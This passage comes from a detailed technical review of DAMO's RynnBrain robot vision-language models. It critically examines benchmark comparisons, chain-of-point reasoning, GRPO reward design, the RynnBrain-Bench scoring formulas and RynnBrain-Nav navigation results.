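| RefSpatial-Bench, 122B | 69.3 | 69.3 | 79.1 |

If we use Qwen's best figures, the base models beat RynnBrain 1.1 on ERQA and EmbSpatial at every size. Some leads are tiny, but on ERQA the 9B and 122B base models lead by about eight points. DAMO's training may have weakened some of the general reasoning that the larger models need for ERQA.

Written reasoning could also account for part of the difference. It adds almost 11 points to Qwen3.5-2B's score on ERQA, which is more than RynnBrain 1.1-2B's lead over Qwen3.5-2B without reasoning. If RynnBrain 1.1-2B answers directly, it nearly matches Qwen3.5-2B's score with reasoning and takes less time, which would be useful on a robot. A fair test would run both models with and without written reasoning.

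RynnBrain 1.1 keeps its lead on RefSpatial-Bench, by about 26 points at 2B and 9 to 10 points at the larger sizes. The lead at 9B would be 30 points if calculated with DAMO's figure for Qwen.

### What remains of the scaling claims

RynnBrain 1.1 improves with size on multi-view reasoning. Its scores on MMSI and MindCube trend upward and are all well above chance. At 9B, it leads Qwen3.5 on MMSI by about 10 points using the Qwen score from Gong and colleagues, compared with 34 in DAMO's table. On MindCube, it leads by about 44 points using the Qwen score from *SpatialMind*. These gains are still large and show that targeted training helps. For the 122B model, there is no believable Qwen score on MMSI to compare with.

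The weaker claim that size alone helps plain models little also has support. Yang and colleagues found that the 78B version of InternVL3 scored only 1.5 points higher on MMSI than the 1B version. But this is a small gain rather than a decline, and newer general models have since scored much higher. Gong and colleagues report 71.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 and 50.4 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is close to RynnBrain 1.1-122B's 52.0. The developers of these general models may also have used spatial training data, but a model evidently doesn't have to be built for robots to do well on this test.

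The claim about localisation depends heavily on DAMO's own benchmark. RynnBrain 1.1-2B beats Qwen3.5-122B on the average of all the localisation tests, but not on either of the two tests from other groups. It trails 58.5 to 69.3 on RefSpatial-Bench and is about level on the pointing half of RoboSpatial, at 59.6 to 59.8.

The tables support the claim that Qwen3.5 catches up in general cognition as model size increases, and outside tests strengthen it. RynnBrain 1.1's average lead on VSI-Bench, ERQA, RoboSpatial and EmbSpatial shrinks from 16.2 points at 2B to 8.5 at 9B and 2.1 at 122B, even with DAMO's own figures for Qwen. A developer who can run the largest model and mainly needs answers to questions about a scene gains little from choosing RynnBrain.

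The study also does not isolate the effect of size, because the 122B model, unlike the two smaller models, was not trained on 3D boxes. Its advantage over the 9B model varies greatly by task, at 11.9 points on RefSpatial-Bench and 6.8 on ERQA but 2.7 on MindCube and 0.1 on VSI-Bench. Cai (2026), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, likewise found that the effect of size differs between spatial abilities, and saw signs that progress was levelling off.

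### Where RynnBrain 1.1 got worse

Most scores rose from February to July, but at 2B, EmbSpatial fell from 79.6 to 73.9 and ERQA stayed at 42.3. RoboSpatial also fell, from 65.6 to 59.6 on pointing and from 64.9 to 60.4 on yes-or-no questions.

Li and colleagues mention these losses. They report that the new 2B model's overall RoboSpatial score fell from 65.2 to 62.1, but 62.1 is higher than both of the component scores, which is impossible for an average. If the components are weighted as they appear to be in the older model's score, the overall score should be about 60, so the real loss is probably closer to five points than three.

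At the next size up, from RynnBrain-8B to RynnBrain 1.1-9B, the pointing score rose from 60.1 to 69.7, but the yes-or-no score fell from 80.0 to 68.0. Even the 122B model scores only 70.6 on yes-or-no questions. The new 3D training can't be the only cause, because the 122B model didn't have it. DAMO also changed the base model and other parts of the data, and it reports no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

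The July report also omits all eight general vision tests, as well as EgoTextVQA and QAEgo4D, where RynnBrain did not improve on its base model in February. Developers who use RynnBrain-8B to check simple spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate, should test the new model on their own questions before switching.

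## RynnBrain-CoP and DAMO's own benchmark

In most of the tests so far, DAMO prompted RynnBrain to answer straight away. RynnBrain-CoP-8B, one of the specialised models, writes out its reasoning first. When it mentions an object or area in that reasoning, it adds a frame number and coordinates to locate it. This method is called chain-of-point (CoP).

Dang and colleagues developed CoP because they think a model that reasons only in words loses track of what it is describing in the scene. It might start with the cup beside the sink and, five sentences later, describe a different cup without noting the change. Other researchers have let models zoom in on part of a picture or generate pictures as they reason. Dang and colleagues object that zooming helps a model see but doesn't tie its reasoning to positions in space, and that generated pictures can contain things that are not in the scene.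 CoP needs neither technique, because RynnBrain can already write locations as text.

### A pillow and a pair of chopsticks

In DAMO's main example, the user asks for the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa to be lifted. The model reasons as follows:

1. It finds the sofa in frame 7 and marks it with four points.
2. It looks for patterned pillows on the sofa and reports two, both with cartoon faces. It adds one box in frame 7, from (213, 185) to (480, 489).
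3. It selects the pillow on the far left, as the user asked, and gives the same box again.
4. It considers the action and decides that the best way to lift a soft object is to grasp its main body.
5. It answers with an affordance point in frame 7, at (347, 369).

The centre of the box is at about (347, 337), so the answer is a point slightly below the middle of the pillow, which seems a sensible place to grasp it. But the model never draws a box around the second pillow. The decisive step is judging which pillow is farther left, and the model does that only in words.

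The method also makes answers longer and slower to generate. The model writes out the sofa's four points three times and the pillow's box three times, a total of 36 coordinates before the two that the robot needs.

In a second example, the model has to move black chopsticks from a container on the left to a metal rack on the right. It puts a box around the chopsticks in frame 2, from (81, 352) to (206, 470), and identifies this as the start of the path. But the path it draws starts at (258, 404), to the right of the box by about 5 per cent of the picture's width, or 100 pixels in a picture 1920 pixels wide. A gripper sent there could easily miss the chopsticks. The model marks the rack in frame 5 but draws the path in frame 2. If the camera moved between the two frames, the end of the path can't be compared directly with the rack's coordinates.

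### Stage one: reasoning marked up by people

DAMO trained RynnBrain-CoP from RynnBrain-8B in two stages. The first was supervised training on finished examples of reasoning. DAMO built them from its existing data for areas, affordances and paths, which already contained the correct final answers:

1. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger Alibaba model, received the instruction and the video frames and drafted the reasoning step by step. It put square brackets around anything that might need a location, such as a piece of flower-patterned wallpaper.
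2. An in-house model labelled each bracketed item as an object or an area.
3. Human annotators reviewed the reasoning and the labels. For each item, they chose the frame that showed it most clearly, then drew a box around an object or placed points on an area.
4. Software inserted the frame numbers and coordinates into the text.

RynnBrain went through these examples once, in batches of 128. Dang and colleagues do not say how many there were.

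Although people did the marking, Qwen3-VL-235B's drafts determined what RynnBrain-CoP learned to reason about. If a draft did not bracket the second pillow as a separate item, the annotators may have had no reason to mark it. This could be how RynnBrain-CoP learned to make such comparisons only in words.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning with GRPO

In the second stage, the model wrote its own reasoning and answers, and a formula scored the results. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the model more likely to produce answers like its better ones. An older method, PPO, uses a second model to estimate the expected score. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question, which saves the memory the second model would need.

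DAMO had the model write five answers to each question. Each answer i received a reward rᵢ, and its advantage Aᵢ was:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the five rewards + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.7. The squared differences from the mean are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the standard deviation is √0.02 ≈ 0.141. The advantages are:

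| Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. The middle answer has no direct effect, even though 0.7 might be an excellent reward for a hard question. Rewards of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86 would give almost the same advantages, so the model can learn from small differences between good answers. If all five rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

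GRPO also limits how far the model can change in one step. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training tries to raise the average of this quantity over the five answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A) − 0.02 × KL

"Clip" means that a ratio below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and a ratio above 1.28 counts as 1.28. If the best answer in the example becomes 1.5 times as likely, its term is capped at 1.28 × 1.41 ≈ 1.8, so making it even more likely gains nothing. The last term, KL, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model. It discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

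DAMO selected 30,000 training samples for this stage. It had the first-stage model attempt each candidate and kept those on which it scored between 40 and 80 out of 100. The model answers each question five times during training, and it learns little when all five answers are equally good, as they tend to be for easy samples, or equally bad, as they are for samples that are too hard or badly labelled. DAMO also added some samples in which the model had chosen the wrong frame. Training went through the set ten times, producing about 1.5 million answers.

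### The three rewards

The foundation model's training gave no credit for a coordinate that was close to the recorded one but not identical. The new rewards depend on where the answer is in the picture. To calculate them, DAMO converts coordinates to a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of the image's width or height.

**Paths.** The reward for a path uses the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine a person on one path and a dog on the other. Both move forward from point to point, and either may wait, but neither may go back. The discrete Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. If p₁, p₂, … are the predicted points and g₁, g₂, … the correct ones, software can calculate it step by step:

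c(i, j) = max( distance from pᵢ to gⱼ, min( c(i−1, j), c(i, j−1), c(i−1, j−1) ) )

Here c(i, j) is the length of lead needed to reach point i on one path and point j on the other. The formula leaves out steps that would go back before the start of a path, and its first value is the distance between the two starting points. The value for the last pair of points is D, the distance between the whole paths.

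Suppose the correct path is (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.5), a straight line across the picture. The model gets both ends right but puts the middle point at (0.5, 0.6), so it is off by 0.1. The values of c are:

| | Correct point 1 | Correct point 2 | Correct point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted point 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Predicted point 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Predicted point 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

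The bottom right value gives D = 0.1. The last points of the two paths coincide, but the lead had to be 0.1 long at the middle. The average error of the three points is 0.033, but the distance reflects the worst part of the path. That suits a robot, because one bad point can send the arm into a shelf. However, the distance would also be 0.1 if all three points were off by 0.1 in the same direction.

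Software first resamples both paths to the same number of evenly spaced points, so the model can't raise its reward just by writing more or fewer points. The reward is exp(−λD), where λ determines how quickly it falls as D grows. Dang and colleagues do not give the value of λ. The path in the example earns 0.90 with λ = 1 and 0.61 with λ = 5. The choice matters less in training than these figures suggest, because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. When the errors are small, changing λ multiplies all these differences by about the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor.

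**Affordances.** The reward for affordance points depends on a distance D, the mean of two averages. The first is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest correct point, and the second is the average distance from each correct point to the nearest predicted point. Suppose a drawer has two knobs, at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5), and the model marks only the first. The first average is 0. The second is (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2, because the second knob is 0.4 from the only prediction. D is therefore 0.1, and the reward is again exp(−λD), with its own λ.

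**Areas.** The reward for an area is the share of the model's points that fall inside a polygon drawn around the correct area. If four out of five points are inside, the reward is 0.8. A point just outside the edge counts the same as one on the other side of the room. The reward doesn't depend on how much of the area the points cover, so a single point in the middle of an empty worktop earns a reward of 1.

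All three rewards compare only the final answer with the correct one and ignore the boxes and points in the reasoning. If the model put a box around the wrong pillow while reasoning but ended with the right point, it would still get the full reward. Only the first stage trained the model directly on those intermediate locations.

### What RynnBrain-Bench contains

DAMO tested RynnBrain-CoP on part of RynnBrain-Bench. The full set has 3,616 video clips with 577,998 frames, or about 160 frames per clip, and 12,000 questions. DAMO created it because existing tests mostly used descriptions of objects in static scenes or asked for a point in a single picture. It covers 21 abilities in four groups:

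| Group | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Object cognition | Describe a marked object's material, function or state, for example, or count objects | GPT-4o grades the answer from 0 to 1 |
| Spatial cognition | Estimate sizes, distances, directions and turns | Numerical accuracy, or a grade from GPT-4o for answers in words |
| Grounding | Choose a frame and draw a box around an object | Correct if the frame shows the object and the box overlaps the true one by more than 50 per cent |
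| Pointing | Choose a frame and mark an area, affordance or path | Formulas much like the training rewards, but zero for a frame without a valid answer |

The grounding group includes plain descriptions, as well as requests that require the model to work out which object would serve a purpose. In one of DAMO's sample spatial questions, the model must say how far clockwise it would have to turn to face a marked object, which is about 10 degrees.

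OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the answers given in words, either as right or wrong or with partial credit in steps of 0.2. This allows a model to get credit for answering "wood and fabric" when the reference answer is "fabric on a wooden frame". But it also makes the score depend on how another model grades, and Dang and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's grades with human ones.

DAMO made the test from its own home videos, the same way it made RynnBrain's training data, but people also cross-checked the answers in several rounds, which should make them fairly reliable. Still, the test resembles RynnBrain's training data much more than any rival's, even if RynnBrain wasn't trained on any of the test homes.

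The prompts also favour RynnBrain. They are worded much like its training prompts and require every model to answer with DAMO's tags and frame numbers. RoboBrain 2.0-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both score 0.0 on grounding, most likely because of the answer format or frame numbering.

### How generous the pointing scores are

For affordances, the test uses only the first half of the training distance, from each predicted point to the nearest correct one. The model that marks one of the drawer's two knobs therefore gets full marks in the test. That is reasonable, since a robot needs only one knob to open the drawer. The score is exp(−d), where d is the average distance. If coordinates run from 0 to 1, as they do in the rewards, an answer in a valid frame earns:

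| Average error, as a share of the image side | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98 |
| 5% | 95 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 50% | 61 |

An error of 10 per cent is large for a robot. If the picture shows two metres of worktop across its width, the gripper would miss the kettle's handle by 20 centimetres, and the answer would still score 90. Grounding is scored much more strictly. If a model draws a box of the right size but places it a third of its width too far to the left of the kettle, the overlap is exactly 50 per cent and the answer scores zero.

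A model could even score fairly well without looking for the target. The centre of a picture is at most 0.71 from any other point, so a model that always pointed there would score at least 49 in a valid frame, and would average about 69 if targets were spread evenly over the picture. Real scores are therefore close together near the top of the scale. On affordances, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 82.9, GPT-5.2 83.3 and RynnBrain-8B 90.4.

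The score also combines two kinds of mistake. RynnBrain-8B's 90.4 could mean that it always chose a valid frame and missed by about 10 per cent of the image side, or that it chose a wrong frame in one case out of twenty and otherwise missed by 5 per cent. A developer would want to know which, because a second camera view or a depth sensor might correct a small miss but not a wrong frame.

The path score has the same problem if λ is 1. A path that runs the wrong way along the line in the earlier example has a Fréchet distance of 0.6, so it would still score 55. With a larger λ, the score would fall faster. The area score doesn't reward wrong answers in this way, which helps explain why it is the lowest of the three for nearly every model.

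### Scores on the whole benchmark

The table shows the six scores that DAMO reports for RynnBrain-Bench. Those for RynnBrain 1.1 and the second set for Gemini 3 Pro come from Li and colleagues:

| Model | Object | Spatial | Grounding | Area | Affordance | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 71.2 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 56.2 | 90.4 | 64.5 |
| RynnBrain-30B | 73.3 | 59.3 | 83.9 | 59.4 | 90.5 | 66.8 |
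| RynnBrain 1.1-122B | 77.0 | 70.0 | 86.6 | 60.7 | 91.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 | 35.0 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 37.2 | 31.4 | 60.0 | 37.6 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.1 | 33.7 | 11.2 | 35.8 | 83.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (February) | 44.6 | 29.0 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (July) | 58.4 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 86.0 | 72.0 |

RynnBrain's lead is largest on the object and spatial questions and on grounding. Many of these items include a frame number and a bounding box in the question or the answer, so part of the lead must come from training on DAMO's format.

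Gemini 3 Pro beats every RynnBrain foundation model, including July's 122B model, on areas and paths. GPT-5.2 also beats them all on paths. These results deserve some weight because the test should have favoured RynnBrain.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose between DAMO's two reports by 13.8 points on objects, 9.5 on spatial questions and 2.9 on grounding. Its other three scores and all of RynnBrain-8B's stayed the same. Li and colleagues do not explain the change. Google may have updated the model, or DAMO may have corrected the prompt or the way it read the answers. An outside model's score on this benchmark can evidently shift by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to RynnBrain.

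### Does chain-of-point reasoning raise the scores?

DAMO compared RynnBrain-CoP-8B with eight other models on the three pointing tests, with written reasoning switched on for all of them. RynnBrain-CoP came first on each test and averaged 73.8. The next highest averages were 65.8 for MiMo-Embodied-7B and 65.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

But this comparison lists Gemini 3 Pro at 83.9 for affordances, 50.7 for areas and 60.6 for paths. The same report's table of large models lists higher scores of 86.0, 61.5 and 72.0, which average 73.2. With the higher scores, RynnBrain-CoP's lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 0.6, and Gemini is ahead on areas and paths. Li and colleagues used the higher scores again in July.

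Several other models also did worse in the comparison with RynnBrain-CoP than in the main tables:

| Model | Average in the CoP comparison | Average in the main tables |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-32B | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0-7B | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.3 | 58.8 |

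For the two Qwen models, the first column shows separate "Thinking" versions that Alibaba trained to reason at length. The 17.5-point drop at the 8B size could support DAMO's view that reasoning in words leads a model away from the scene. It could also come from long answers that ended too early or did not follow the format. Either way, a fair comparison sets RynnBrain-CoP against each rival in its best mode, since a developer would choose that one.

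A comparison within the RynnBrain family gives a better idea of what the extra training achieved:

| Model | Affordance | Area | Path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| RynnBrain-30B | 90.5 | 59.4 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 90.7 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 73.4 |

RynnBrain-CoP scores 3.4 points higher on areas and 6.7 higher on paths than the model it started from, and 0.1 lower on affordances. RynnBrain-8B and RynnBrain-30B also pass 90 on affordances in the paper's main tables, although Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain-CoP is the only model to do so. They also credit the reasoning method with RynnBrain-CoP's 16-point lead over RoboBrain 2.0-32B, but RynnBrain-8B leads that model by almost 10 points without it.

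How DAMO selected training samples may explain why affordances did not improve. It kept samples that scored between 40 and 80 on the test's own formulas. For an affordance in a valid frame, a score of 80 means an error of 22 per cent of the image side, so DAMO left out anything more accurate as too easy. Most of RynnBrain's affordance answers must have been more accurate than that. The remaining samples would have been bad misses, doubtful annotations and wrong frames, which would have done little to help the model learn to move a point from the edge of a handle to its middle. Typical answers for areas and paths, by contrast, score between 40 and 80.

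It is also unclear how much of the gain on paths and areas comes from the reasoning. The second stage rewarded the model for almost exactly what the test measures, and that reinforcement learning could have raised the scores without any written reasoning. Dang and colleagues don't report a comparison in which RynnBrain-8B gets the same rewards but answers directly, which would show how much the reasoning adds. They also don't report one that keeps the reasoning but removes the coordinates, which would show whether the coordinates make a difference.

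RynnBrain 1.1-9B scores within half a point of RynnBrain-CoP without this training. This comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect either, because RynnBrain 1.1-9B has a newer base model and more data, including a set called RynnBrain-Thinking that was meant to match the base model's written reasoning. Still, a developer who wants better paths can get most of the improvement from the newer foundation model.

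Dang and colleagues also say that chain-of-point reasoning improves counting. That is plausible, since a model that marks each chair as it counts is less likely to count one twice. But they give no counting score for RynnBrain-CoP, and no score of any kind for it on a public benchmark.

### The claim about hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that is not in the picture. Dang and colleagues call chain-of-point reasoning "hallucination-resistant" and say that the second stage of training reduced hallucinations. Their evidence is the pointing scores, which show how close the final answer is to the right place. They did not measure how often RynnBrain-CoP or any other model hallucinates.

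There is good reason to expect some benefit. To write a box for the pillow, the model has to choose one location in one frame, and everything it writes afterwards can use that location. The box also gives other software a specific part of the image to check, which reasoning in words alone does not. A robot could crop frame 7 to the area between (213, 185) and (480, 489), use a second model to check whether the crop shows a patterned pillow, and stop before moving if it doesn't.

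However, a model can write coordinates for an imaginary object as easily as for a real one, and the training may encourage this. In the first stage, annotators marked a location for each item that remained in the reasoning, and Dang and colleagues describe no examples in which the right conclusion was that the object was missing. The second stage did not penalize an invented object in the middle of the reasoning if the final point was right. The model can also give an answer that doesn't match a location it has just written down, as in the chopsticks example.

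A suitable test would ask RynnBrain-CoP, RynnBrain-8B and a version that reasons only in words to lift or move objects, some of which are not in the video, similar to Google's request to point to a unicorn in a kitchen. People would count how often each model invents a missing object and how often the boxes in the reasoning contain the objects described in the text.

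## RynnBrain-Nav: following directions in simulated homes

RynnBrain-Nav-8B, which DAMO trained from RynnBrain-8B, guides an agent through a building using written directions such as "Walk through the door and over the overpass. Wait on the white circular rug." Every answer the model gives moves the agent, so a mistake changes what the agent's camera shows from then on, unlike in a question-and-answer test, where a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question.

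The building is a 3D scan of a real one, and a simulator called Habitat draws the view from wherever the agent stands. The agent has no map. It receives the directions, along with one picture at a time from a single forward-facing camera. After each picture, it moves forward 30 centimetres, turns left or right by 15 degrees, or stops, which ends the attempt. A right-angle turn takes six actions, and moving ten metres in a straight line takes about 33.

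The model writes its actions as plain words, such as "TURN LEFT". It does not use the boxes, points and paths that RynnBrain learned for marking places, so any benefit from that training has to be indirect.

### The two tests

Dang and colleagues tested the model on R2R-CE (Room-to-Room) and RxR-CE (Room-Across-Room). "CE" stands for continuous environments, in which the agent can walk anywhere on the floor instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints.

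R2R-CE has short English directions, and the correct route is the shortest one. RxR-CE has longer directions in English, Hindi and Telugu, and its routes can be indirect. One of DAMO's RxR-CE examples starts at a table with 12 drawers, goes through a bedroom, between a chair and a coffee table, past two potted plants and down a winding staircase, and ends at a circular design on the floor.

DAMO used the "validation unseen" routes, which are in buildings not covered by the training routes. According to *Verify then Steer* (2026), R2R-CE has 1,839 of these routes and RxR-CE has 11,006.

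DAMO's description of the actions may not match the usual settings. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), which describes another Alibaba navigation model, gives Habitat's default step as 25 centimetres, and *MATCH* (2026) reports that RxR-CE normally uses 30-degree turns. DAMO may have changed the settings or described them loosely.

### Training on correct routes, then on the agent's own mistakes

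DAMO first collected 450,000 video clips of correct routes in 60 scanned buildings, using directions from R2R, RxR and R2R-EnvDrop, which has additional machine-written directions. It added 300,000 samples from the ScaleVLN dataset for more varied surroundings.

Each route became a dialogue of alternating pictures and actions, as in StreamVLN. This greatly reduces computing. The dialogue for a 50-step route contains 50 pictures, whereas if every step were a separate example with all the earlier pictures, the model would have to process 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275.

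One possible drawback of this format is that a model can learn to rely on the correct earlier actions instead of the pictures, as Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robostral Navigate*. For example, after nine forward steps, a tenth is a good guess even with the camera covered. Majumdar and colleagues hid the earlier actions when they trained the French company Mistral's navigation model. Dang and colleagues don't describe doing this for RynnBrain-Nav.

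Training only on correct routes also gives the agent little practice in recovering from mistakes. If it turns 15 degrees too little at a doorway, for example, and ends up facing the door frame, it has seen few views like this in training. Its next action may well be wrong too, and take it further off course.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by training the model on situations that it gets itself into:

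1. The agent follows directions in the simulator and makes its own mistakes.
2. A reliable guide supplies the correct action at each place the agent reaches. In a simulator, this can be a route-finding program with access to the whole map.
3. The developers add these examples to the original data and train the model again.

DAMO's first round of DAgger raised the success rate from 50.6 to 56.4 per cent, and the second raised it to 58.5. The third made little difference. The final R2R-CE score is 58.6, so DAMO probably measured its progress on the same routes as the final test. This can inflate a score slightly, because developers can keep whichever version does best. Other developers face the same problem. *PoseVLN* (2026) reports that the official server for a separate test with secret goals closed in January 2026, and that the organisers now recommend the validation routes.

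### How the tests measure success

- **Success rate** is the share of attempts in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal.
- **Oracle success** is the share in which it comes within 3 metres at any point, whether or not it stops there.
- **Navigation error** is the average walking distance between the agent's final position and the goal.
- **SPL** (success weighted by path length) gives less credit for a successful attempt if the agent took a detour.
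- **nDTW** (normalised dynamic time warping) measures how closely the agent kept to the described route.

The formula for SPL over N attempts is:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the distance the agent walked. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three attempts. In the first, the agent walks 12.5 metres and stops 2 metres from the goal, which scores 10 ÷ 12.5 = 0.8. In the second, it walks straight to the goal and scores 1. In the third, it stops 5 metres away and scores 0. The success rate is 67 per cent, but SPL is (0.8 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 60 per cent.

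To calculate nDTW, software matches the points of the two paths in order and adds up the distances between matched points. The score is exp(−D ÷ 3n), where D is that sum in metres and n is the number of points on the correct path. If every point has one match 1.5 metres away, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. nDTW counts every point on a path, whereas the Fréchet distance used to train RynnBrain-CoP depends on the worst one.

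### Results against earlier systems

The table compares RynnBrain-Nav with StreamVLN, which also uses one ordinary camera, and with ETPNav, which has a panoramic view, depth readings and a record of its own movement. All figures come from Dang and colleagues:

| Test | Measure | RynnBrain-Nav-8B | StreamVLN | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | Success (%) | 58.6 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| | Oracle success (%) | 71.6 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
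| | SPL (%) | 49.6 | 51.9 | 49.0 |
| | Navigation error (m) | 4.92 | 4.98 | 4.71 |
| RxR-CE | Success (%) | 56.1 | 52.9 | 54.7 |
| | SPL (%) | 49.6 | 46.0 | 44.8 |
| | nDTW (%) | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| | Navigation error (m) | 6.20 | 6.22 | 5.64 |

RynnBrain-Nav has the highest success rate on both tests, but it leads StreamVLN on R2R-CE by only 1.7 points, or about 31 of 1,839 routes, which could easily be due to chance. Its 3.2-point lead on RxR-CE is less likely to be due to chance because that test has more routes.

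StreamVLN takes more direct routes than RynnBrain-Nav on R2R-CE. The average path efficiency of successful attempts (SPL divided by success rate) is 91 per cent for StreamVLN and 85 per cent for RynnBrain-Nav. StreamVLN also keeps closer to the described route on RxR-CE. According to *Dynamic Topology Awareness* (2026), researchers using RxR-CE usually give most weight to nDTW, which measures this, and a related measure, because an agent can reach the goal by a shortcut and ignore half of the directions.

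The text of DAMO's report contradicts this table in several places. It says RynnBrain-Nav has the lowest navigation error on R2R-CE, but ETPNav has a lower one, as does a panoramic system trained on ScaleVLN, at 4.80 metres. For RxR-CE, the text repeats the R2R-CE error of 4.92 metres, but the table gives 6.20, and ETPNav's error is again lower. The text also ranks RynnBrain-Nav second for SPL on R2R-CE, but it is third. The identical SPL of 49.6 on both tests may be a coincidence or another copying mistake.

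Dang and colleagues call these results state of the art, but their table leaves out DualVLN, a 2025 system. DualVLN had already reached 64.3 per cent on R2R-CE and 61.4 per cent on RxR-CE with one camera, according to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*.

### Walking past the goal

On R2R-CE, RynnBrain-Nav's oracle success rate is 13 points higher than its actual success rate. In about 240 attempts, the agent came within 3 metres of the goal, close enough to succeed, but ended up farther away. Stopping too early therefore cannot explain these failures. A typical one might be to reach the right barstools, walk on and stop in the next room.

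Dang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right area but is not precise enough about stopping. Luck may account for part of the gap, since an agent that wanders has more chances to pass near the goal, and RynnBrain-Nav does take longer routes than StreamVLN. Even so, other single-camera systems lose far fewer points at this stage:

| System | Published | Oracle success, R2R-CE | Success, R2R-CE | Gap | Success, RxR-CE |
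|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualVLN | 2025 | 70.7 | 64.3 | 6.4 | 61.4 |
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | February 2026 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 13.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June 2026 | 72.7 | 65.7 | 7.0 | 73.4 |
| Robostral Navigate | July 2026 | 81.3 | 77.4 | 3.9 | 75.1 |
| MELIOR-N | November 2026 | 73.6 | 70.5 | 3.1 | not given |

The figures for MELIOR-N come from *X-Nav Technical Report* (2026). MELIOR-N comes near the goal only 2 percentage points more often than RynnBrain-Nav but succeeds 12 points more often, so RynnBrain-Nav could probably improve a great deal just by stopping more accurately.

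Majumdar and colleagues improved their model with reinforcement learning after its first stage of training. The reward rises as the agent's final position gets closer to the goal but levels off within 2 metres, where the agent gains nothing by moving further. This stage raised success on R2R-CE from 73.4 to 77.4 per cent. DAMO used reinforcement learning for RynnBrain-CoP but describes only supervised training and DAgger for navigation.

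Robostral Navigate also uses pointing directly. It marks a place in the camera image, and a smaller model works out how to get there. RynnBrain was trained to mark free floor space, which would suit this method, but DAMO did not use the method.

The RxR-CE scores are harder to compare than the R2R-CE scores because Robostral Navigate's score covers only the English directions. A perfect score on RxR-CE may also be impossible. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports that 99 of the 3,669 English goals could not be reached on the researchers' map of the walkable floor.

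### What RynnBrain's training contributed

To measure how much the foundation model helped, Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain on the same navigation data and compared them on R2R-CE. RynnBrain did better at every size. At 2B, it led by 7.2 points in success rate and 7.6 in SPL, which is too much to explain by chance in which routes were chosen. This is better evidence for RynnBrain than its narrow win over StreamVLN, because Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain had the same design and navigation training.

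However, the comparison left out the repeated rounds of DAgger, which later added about 8 points to RynnBrain-Nav-8B. DAgger might have helped Qwen3-VL as much or more, since Qwen3-VL made more mistakes to correct, so it is unclear how much of RynnBrain's advantage would remain in a finished navigation model.

Both families improved from 2B to 8B, but the 30B mixture-of-experts model did not beat the 8B one in the early stages of training. Dang and colleagues suggest that a network that is only partly active may not suit navigation, or may need a different training method.

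Alibaba's Qwen Team built Qwen-RobotNav on the ordinary base model, Qwen3-VL, with more navigation training but without RynnBrain's training. With one camera, the 8B version beats RynnBrain-Nav by 7 points on R2R-CE and 17 on RxR-CE. With cameras facing in four directions, it reaches 72.1 per cent on R2R-CE and 76.5 per cent on RxR-CE.

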